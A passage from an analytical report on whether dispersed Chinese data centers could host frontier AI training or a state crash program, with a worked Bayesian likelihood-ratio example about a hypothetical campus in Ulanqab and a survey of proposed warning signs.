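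### What developers have tried

American companies already train models across more than one cluster of chips. *SDR-RDMA* (2025) quotes OpenAI's remark about GPT-4.5 that "We had to go to multi-cluster training". Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the company's network for AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits. At 400 terabits per second, the 2-terabyte update would take 0.04 seconds to send, although Microsoft's figure may cover the whole network rather than one link.

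The most useful Chinese test for an analyst comes from China Telecom and Huawei. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3 percent loss of performance when using 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart. CAICT's 2026 report on intelligent computing services, probably describing the same trial, calls its 1.1-millisecond delay astonishing. A signal takes about that long to travel through 110 kilometers of fiber and back, so the figure mostly shows that the equipment added little delay.

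*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale system, which has trained a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 AI chips in up to nine clusters, with 6 percent overhead compared with a single cluster. A central server collects the updates, so no cluster has to wait for the others. In controlled tests, this was up to 4.67 times as efficient as methods that made the clusters wait.

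The system is in regular use, and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a national key laboratory helped build it, so Chinese institutions can already train a fairly large model on several clusters at once. The significance of the 6 percent figure depends on how far apart the clusters were, and some could have been close together. The run was also small by frontier standards. If all the chips were Ascend 910Cs, 10,000 of them would equal about 7,600 H100s, a thirteenth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

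### The Future Network Test Facility

The Future Network Test Facility, whose official English name is China Environment for Network Innovation, opened in Nanjing on December 3, 2025. It links 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometers of fiber. The government included it in a science infrastructure plan in 2013, nine years before Eastern Data, Western Computing began. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) describes it as an open testbed that can run 4,096 service tests in parallel.

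Foreign coverage made the network sound like a national supercomputer. According to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025), the network essentially lets China's top computing centers work as one system, with 98 percent of a single center's efficiency.

The original report, by Jin Feng in Science and Technology Daily, is narrower. Jin wrote that for the same amount of computing, data centers pooled across 2,000 kilometers can reach 98 percent of a single data center's computing efficiency. The sentence follows a passage on training large AI models, so the figure probably refers to AI training. But Jin gives no model, chip count or link speed, and doesn't report that anyone had joined the country's largest data centers.

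The article also covers two tests that are easy to confuse with the one behind the 98 percent figure. In one, engineers moved 72 terabytes of radio telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in about 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the traditional internet. The 699-day figure implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than ordinary home broadband, so the comparison overstates the facility's advantage.

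The same demonstration produced a better result. When the engineers added competing traffic, a channel with a guaranteed 50 gigabits per second kept its speed, while an ordinary channel fell from 42 gigabits per second to less than one. Steady bandwidth is valuable for training, but the demonstration tested a file transfer, where a delay doesn't leave thousands of chips idle as it can in training.

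The other test did involve training. Liu Yunjie, the project's chief, said that a model in the 100-billion-parameter class needs more than 500,000 training rounds, each taking about 16 seconds on the facility. That comes to about 93 days. When other traffic competes for bandwidth and none is guaranteed, each round takes over 20 seconds longer, which would add nearly four months. These totals look like they were projected from the time one round takes, since Jin doesn't report a finished model.

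The link speed for this test is also unclear. A full update for 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 50 gigabits per second would take 32 seconds, twice as long as the entire round. The engineers must have used a faster link or sent less data, perhaps by dividing the model's layers among sites as Zhou and colleagues propose.

The white paper also suggests that "pooling" usually means combining data centers for small jobs. Zhou and colleagues want to pool data centers so that ordinary companies can adapt existing models, and their typical job uses a few dozen chips for three days. A 98 percent result for such a job would be weak evidence of how a run with 100,000 chips would perform. Lei and colleagues lost 3 percent over 120 kilometers, so losing only 2 percent over 2,000 kilometers would be remarkable if the workloads were similar.

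### Sharing out jobs

The national computing network that Beijing promoted in 2026 mainly distributes many customers' jobs. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) lists it among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and the power grid. By June, China had more than 70 transmission routes between computing hubs and important regions. A national platform was connecting to others in 31 provincial-level regions, and its marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 200 service providers. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that AI developers can get computing from the network on demand.

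A scheduler sends each job to a data center with room for it, so it could keep a hundred data centers busy without any two of them exchanging model updates. For example, CAICT describes a Shenzhen platform, connected to more than 130 pools of computing, that helped a start-up train a large model on chips in Guizhou. Those chips could all have been in one building, even though they were far from the customer.

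Even scheduling is at an early stage. In August 2025, Zhou and colleagues described the typical platform as a marketplace that matched buyers with sellers but could not schedule work. They knew of no system anywhere that automatically spread one model over centers with different owners, chips and locations. A year later, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) still described many "computing silos" with different standards.

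More experiments will follow, and most will belong in the baseline. The program's 2023 implementation opinions told officials to explore ways to connect and schedule computing resources across owners, chip types and locations. A telecom operator that trains a model in two cities may just be following that instruction.

The network could still help a crash program. Officials would know where the spare chips were and could move other customers' jobs elsewhere to free up a large site, so they would not need to train across sites.

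### Owners, chips and neighboring campuses

Zhou and colleagues describe China's advanced computing as "few, mixed and scattered", partly because local governments have spread the chips among cities through their own construction projects. When a model is trained on mixed chips, the faster ones may sit idle until the slower ones finish. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two telecom operators have announced training on mixed chips across 1,500 kilometers, but Zhou and colleagues complain that such announcements contain few details.

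When data centers have different owners, firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls also make training harder, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026). The links between sites need improvement too. *ScaleAcross* (2026) reports that the fast protocol common inside AI clusters does not naturally extend over long distances, and *SDR-RDMA* found that resending lost data over long-distance links can be inefficient.

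A government could overcome some of these obstacles more easily than a company. It can order two owners to cooperate, and the state telecom operators run long-distance networks as well as data centers. But a government can't make different chips compatible by decree, so a state program would do best to pick a few large sites with the same hardware.

Commercial developers make similar choices. Zhou and colleagues say that those training the largest general models use at most three sites, prefer sites that share an owner, chip type and city, and move the servers together if possible. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses and to split a run mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. That reason for splitting is weaker in China, where some transmission lines carry more than 10 gigawatts.

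Neighboring campuses are the most important exception. Huawei's campus at Horinger and VNET's in Ulanqab are probably a little over 100 kilometers apart, close to the distance in the China Telecom and Huawei trial. Together they have an estimated 204,000 H100-equivalents, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4, and Epoch AI assumes that both mostly use Ascend 910C chips. They have different owners, and there is no evidence that anyone has linked them. But an analyst who rules out each campus as too small for a frontier training run could miss a run that uses both.

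The connection would also be hard to notice. At Epoch AI's US price of about $53,000 per kilometer, burying 120 kilometers of fiber would cost $6.4 million, a thousandth of the estimated cost of Horinger. The operators might already have spare fiber on the route, and satellite images can't show traffic in a buried cable.

### How much weight dispersion can bear

A distance of up to about 120 kilometers between data centers is only weak evidence that they are used for ordinary work rather than frontier training. An analyst should add up the computing capacity of campuses within that distance that share a tenant and a chip type, then check whether the total is enough for a frontier run. This working limit comes from one trial with 1,024 GPUs, so later experiments could change it.

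At 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers, joint training is less likely but still possible. The developer would need dedicated links with very high bandwidth or would have to exchange updates less often. The public Chinese results at this range lack the details needed to judge them. Two large campuses in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou with one owner and identical chips would deserve more suspicion than twenty small centers in a single province.

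Dispersion is much stronger evidence against a single training run when the sites are small and have many owners and several kinds of chips. Jiangsu's hundreds of mostly modest data centers are probably an example. Epoch AI sees little benefit in spreading a run over a thousand or more very small sites, except perhaps to conceal it, and this would require different methods from those in its 23-site plan. Even a government that wanted secrecy could more easily hide a run in a few large commercial campuses.

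## Weighing the evidence on one new site

Suppose, as an invented example, that satellite images show a new campus going up in the Jining data park in Ulanqab, part of the program's Horinger cluster. It will have 200 megawatts of IT power in two buildings of 100 megawatts each, a size that Chinese developers routinely finish in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. The campus would hold about 96,000 H100-equivalents, close to what xAI used to train Grok 4, if it had the mix of Huawei chips at Horinger, and none if it had only ordinary servers. An analyst wants to know whether the campus is for AI chips, whether those chips will train a frontier model, and whether the site belongs to a state crash program.

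### Odds and likelihood ratios

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's tests of probability methods, explained a way to combine such evidence. As Zlotnick wrote in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the analyst starts with the odds of one explanation over another and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

Revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

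The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it isn't, so the ratio is 2. If the odds of war were 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, they are now 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it looks.

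The prior odds should reflect the base rate, which is how common something is among similar cases. Some methods ignore it, including one in which intelligence analysts learn to tally the evidence consistent with each competing explanation. The National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, note the objection that this method gives no weight to how plausible each explanation was beforehand. A large chip order is consistent with both a crash program and a chatbot business, but chatbot businesses are far more common.

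### Where to start

SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, and Cottier and Bye found only two campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Including Horinger, that makes roughly three in 1,000, though the two groups may count buildings and campuses differently. This is the rate for sites with a great deal of AI computing, so the rate for frontier training must be lower.

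For a new campus in Ulanqab, 0.3 percent is much too low. SemiAnalysis counts 24 gigawatts across 1,000 facilities, an average of 24 megawatts each, so the hypothetical campus is about eight times the average size. Many of the older facilities were also built for ordinary servers, whereas Caixin Global reported that most of Ulanqab's 84 projects are intelligent computing centers. A 60 percent starting probability that the new campus is for AI chips is reasonable. It could be higher, but local incentives encourage developers to use the "intelligent computing" label loosely.

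The share of AI campuses that train frontier models is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis counts about 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with delivery dates, enough for 100 campuses of 200 megawatts. If half of them hold AI chips, and five Chinese developers each train a frontier model at one of those 50, the share is 10 percent. Multiplying 60 percent by 10 percent gives a 6 percent chance that the new campus will be a frontier training site. This estimate uses only the campus's size, age and location, and it is twenty times the rate for a random Chinese data center.

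### Adding the evidence

The table adds six signs in the order an analyst might learn of them. Every ratio is an assumption. The first column of ratios compares AI chips with ordinary servers, and the second compares frontier training with other AI work. The last two columns give the updated probabilities after each sign.

| Sign | Ratio for AI chips | Ratio for frontier training | AI chips | Frontier training |
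|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 60% | 6% |
| Site in a hub cluster | 1 | 1 | 60% | 6% |
| State telecom operator as owner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 57% | 5% |
| New substation | 1.1 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| Dense cooling on both buildings | 10 | 1 | 94% | 9% |
| Lease to a leading AI developer | 3 | 5 | 98% | 33% |
| Delivery of over 100,000 AI chips | 10 | 3 | Over 99% | 60% |

For example, the odds that the site has AI chips are about 1.5 to 1 before the analyst sees the cooling. Multiplying by 10 for the cooling gives 15 to 1, or 94 percent. The last column is the probability of AI chips multiplied by the share of such AI campuses that train frontier models. After the lease, the probability is 98 percent and the share is one in three, which gives 33 percent.

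The hub address has a ratio of 1 because the starting point already includes Ulanqab. A state owner is only slightly more likely at an ordinary site than at a frontier training site, because state telecom operators often rent space to private companies. Any campus of this size needs a substation. China's grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so new electrical equipment is going up all over the country.

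Dense cooling is much more informative, as the contrast between Horinger's zones showed. The ratio is 10 rather than 50 because Chinese policy encourages liquid cooling for ordinary servers too. The absence of dense cooling would be weaker evidence than its presence. If 80 percent of AI campuses and 8 percent of ordinary ones have it, which gives the ratio of 10, then 20 percent of AI campuses and 92 percent of ordinary ones lack it, a ratio of about 0.22. Roofs without dense cooling would therefore lower the probability of AI chips from 60 to 24 percent. That is still a real chance, since the owner may have put the cooling indoors or may add it later.

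Cooling has a likelihood ratio of 1 for frontier training because training and inference produce the same heat. Sharper roof photographs therefore could not raise the estimate for frontier training above about 9 percent.

The lease is evidence of frontier training because few Chinese companies can train a frontier model. Its ratio is only 5 because those companies also need space to run their models. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly plans a 160,000-chip inference site. The chip deliveries would be hard to miss. If the campus used as much power per chip as Horinger, it would need about 133,000 Ascend 910Cs, a seventh of all that Huawei had sold by March 2026. With the newer 950DT, it would need about 113,000 chips, a third of Huawei's expected output for the year.

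### Related evidence

The 60 percent at the bottom of the table is too high because the lease and the chip deliveries are related. A leading developer that rents 200 megawatts will fill the space with AI chips whether it plans to use them for training or inference. Once the analyst knows about the lease, the deliveries add little evidence that the site is for training.

Zlotnick illustrates the same problem with an invasion. A large country threatens a small neighbor for weeks, then moves troops to the border before invading. The troop movement looks like strong evidence in hindsight, but its likelihood ratio was close to 1 at the time. The earlier threats had already ruled out a peaceful explanation, and a country that wanted only to intimidate its neighbor would also have moved troops.

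In Ulanqab, the lease rules out much of the ordinary AI business, such as renting chips to small companies. That leaves inference by the same developer as the main alternative to frontier training. Inference would need just as many chips, so a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for the deliveries is more reasonable than 3. Using 1.2 lowers the final estimate from 60 to 37 percent.

Repeated news stories can exaggerate the result much more, because several can come from one person, as they did for Z.AI's gigawatt data center. Suppose an analyst finds three stories about the Ulanqab lease and gives each a ratio of 5. The combined ratio of 125 raises the probability of frontier training from 9 percent to more than 90 percent. If all three stories come from the same person, the probability should be 33 percent at most.

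The estimate will be lower if the report of a lease could be wrong. Suppose leading developers lease half of all frontier training sites and a tenth of other AI campuses, and the press reports every lease. If false rumors also arise at a tenth of the campuses without a lease, reports will appear for 55 percent of frontier training sites and 19 percent of the others. Reports would then be 2.9 times as common at frontier sites as at other campuses, instead of 5 times, and the estimate would fall from 33 to 22 percent. A signed lease in a company filing would bring it most of the way back to 33 percent.

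### Other assumptions

Reasonable people could choose quite different numbers, so the next table repeats the calculation with three sets. Each set allows for the link between the lease and the deliveries.

| Analyst | AI campuses that train frontier models | Ratio for the lease | Ratio for the deliveries | Final estimate for frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 1 in 30 | 2 | 1.2 | 7% |
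| Middle | 1 in 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 37% |
| Worried | 1 in 4 | 8 | 2 | 82% |

The worried analyst's estimate is almost twelve times the skeptic's, though both use the same photographs and records. Much of the gap comes from the starting share. If the middle analyst changed only the starting share, the estimate would be 16 percent with the skeptic's figure and 64 percent with the worried analyst's. A good list of which Chinese AI campuses train large models would therefore improve the estimate more than another image of this site.

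The conclusion about AI chips depends much less on the starting estimate. An analyst who started at 20 percent instead of 60 would still reach 71 percent from the cooling evidence alone.

Brief training can make such judgments more consistent, as *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found in an experiment with 43 analysts. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, and they are hard to check against experience. Zlotnick points out that the status quo usually continues, so even a long series of tests includes few of the surprises that a warning system is meant to catch.

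### Whether it is a crash program

Experts disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Kyle Chan testified to a U.S. House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want AI as a general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes a movement, led by scientists and companies, that is gradually gaining influence in Beijing, rather than a Manhattan Project. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes China's frontier research and its use of AI as a single state-directed project, and CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* lists the national government among those seeking AGI.

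Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If "state-directed project" covers all of China's industrial policy for AI, then nearly every AI campus belongs to one, and photographs and leases can't help an analyst decide whether a particular campus does. Chan's and Qian's accounts make a state-directed project in the narrower sense of a crash program unlikely at present, but they don't rule one out. Suppose one in 50 Chinese frontier training sites belongs to a crash program. The middle analyst's estimate of the chance that the Ulanqab campus belongs to one is then 2 percent of 37 percent, or about 0.7 percent. Someone more persuaded by the Jamestown Foundation might assume one in five, which gives about 7 percent.

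A probability of 0.7 percent may justify buying another satellite image, but it is far too low to justify sabotage, which some American writers expect governments to use against a rival's project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines this idea, proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and describes how it could go wrong. In its example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Washington prepares to sabotage the project, and China may retaliate.

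#### Published proposals for warning signs

For *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a database of Chinese people, institutions and research, and a prototype "watchboard" to warn of developments toward general AI. After DeepSeek's rise, another CSET paper found that the United States and its allies still had no reliable system for tracking China's progress.

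Other proposals come from research on enforcing international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Six include satellite surveillance, five power monitoring and five whistleblower protections. Only two, both by Scher and co-authors, include monitoring where AI researchers work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests interviews and intelligence from spies and leaks. These methods are meant to find undeclared chips and data centers. Most would be little help with the Ulanqab campus, which is in plain view, but employment records could help. If leading researchers left several competing companies for one employer within a few months, that would suggest someone was concentrating staff as well as chips.

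AI Frontiers argues that counting chips and data centers is too narrow, and that analysts should also track algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy. These would help analysts judge China's progress, but a better algorithm from a private laboratory wouldn't show that the state was directing the laboratory's work.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China was racing to AGI, suggests the sign that could point most directly to a crash program: the government or major investors "radically centralizing resources" while changing their tone in public. It found no centralized push at the time and described Chinese chips as spread thinly over many small clusters.

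The centralization is probably better evidence than the tone. Qian points out that Chinese laboratories do similar work without using American terms for it. For example, the developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, but didn't present this as a step toward self-improving AI. Official language, on the other hand, can make AGI sound like a higher priority than it is. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths toward AGI, yet the government's practical AI agenda still puts deployment first.

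#### Departures from the baseline

The narrow definition of a crash program suggests three things to look for around the Ulanqab campus. The ratios below are assumptions and apply only if the campus is already training a frontier model.

Suppose the campus fills up with chips while Alibaba and China Mobile wait for ones they have already ordered. Officials could have redirected the supply, but Huawei may instead be short of memory or have found a customer willing to pay more. Evidence that Huawei gave up money would point towards a government order. A higher bidder should have paid it a better price, whereas an order from Beijing could leave it paying penalties to customers it would rather have served. If the record shows that kind of loss, a likelihood ratio of 10 is reasonable, which would raise the probability of a crash program from 2 to 17 percent.

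*Exemption from hub rules.* The owner might skip national approval, exceed the energy limits or start building without a purchase agreement. Many of the rules allow exceptions "in principle", and local officials have long relaxed rules for investors they want to attract. A ratio of 3 seems generous for a single exemption. Several exemptions from different ministries would be stronger evidence, because no local government could grant them all.

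*One user across several campuses.* ByteDance already rents space from many landlords, so a shared tenant alone is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if a state laboratory took over halls at Huawei's, VNET's and Alibaba's campuses at the same time, with the same kind of chip in each. Three competitors would seldom give the same customer their best space in the same quarter without pressure. A likelihood ratio of 5 might be right for that pattern, compared with little more than 1 for an ordinary shared tenant.

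If all three appeared and were independent, the combined ratio would be 150 and the probability about 75 percent. But they probably wouldn't be independent, because a politically favored private company could get early deliveries, exemptions and extra space without any national program. The analyst should therefore apply the same discount as for the lease and the chip deliveries.

American actions need different treatment because they could cause a Chinese program rather than result from one. If Washington funded its own Manhattan Project for AGI, for example, Beijing might start a crash program in response. Zlotnick compares this with President Kennedy's warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba, which Kennedy meant to make the shipments less likely. For such cases he suggests that analysts imagine even odds before the news, estimate what the odds would be after it, and use that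 estimate as the ratio.

### Private companies could do the same

Private companies building for profit could produce nearly everything in the first table, and they have the money to do it. The Ulanqab campus would cost about $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. That total, which excludes ByteDance, the biggest spender, would pay for two and a half such campuses. At that pace, the three companies would take two and a half years to spend the $200 billion in Predd and colleagues' crash program.

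This objection is right about construction, and it explains why the estimate for a crash program stayed below 1 percent even when the presence of AI chips was almost certain. It is much weaker against signs that someone has been ordered to take a loss. A company seeking profit may outbid its rivals for chips, but it has no reason to leave its own paying customers without them. These signs are still uncertain, because a company might accept a loss for a year to win a market, and outsiders rarely see the contracts.

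### The baseline moves

All of these ratios will go out of date. Zlotnick warned that evidence about a government's policy loses value over time because governments change their minds. His example was Soviet leaders' assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was only defensive. Evidence about a building also loses value. In 2022, officials intended the western hubs for storage and background work, so a large AI campus in Ulanqab would have been a surprise, and an analyst might have given it a ratio of 10 as a sign of a crash program. An analyst still using that ratio in late 2026 would give every frontier training site in the city a 17 percent probability of belonging to a crash program, including sites that private companies had built there for cheap power.

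State coordination is becoming ordinary too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, says the 15th Five-Year Plan tries to get more out of existing computing hardware through national planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud services. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes a "mega-cluster" at Wuhu, part of Beijing's effort to oversee a fragmented industry, where 15 companies have built data centers for a total of $37 billion. Officials who pool chips or move customers between data centers may therefore be following a published policy. The ratio of 5 for one user across several campuses could fall to 2 within a couple of years.

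Updating the baseline creates the opposite danger. If Beijing built up a crash program gradually, each step would look normal beside the year before, and an analyst who kept adjusting the baseline would never find anything unusual. According to the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a CIA book, analysts too often fit new information into their existing model when they should use it to question the model's premises. Here, the premise to question is that commercial demand explains the AI campuses.

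One safeguard is to keep a dated copy of each year's baseline and compare the Ulanqab campus with the old versions as well as the latest one. A campus that would have been extraordinary in 2022 but is ordinary in 2026 doesn't indicate a crash program, though the analyst should be able to explain what changed. If the explanation is commercial demand, there should be customers paying for the computing, and an analyst who finds the chips but no sign of those customers should reconsider that explanation.
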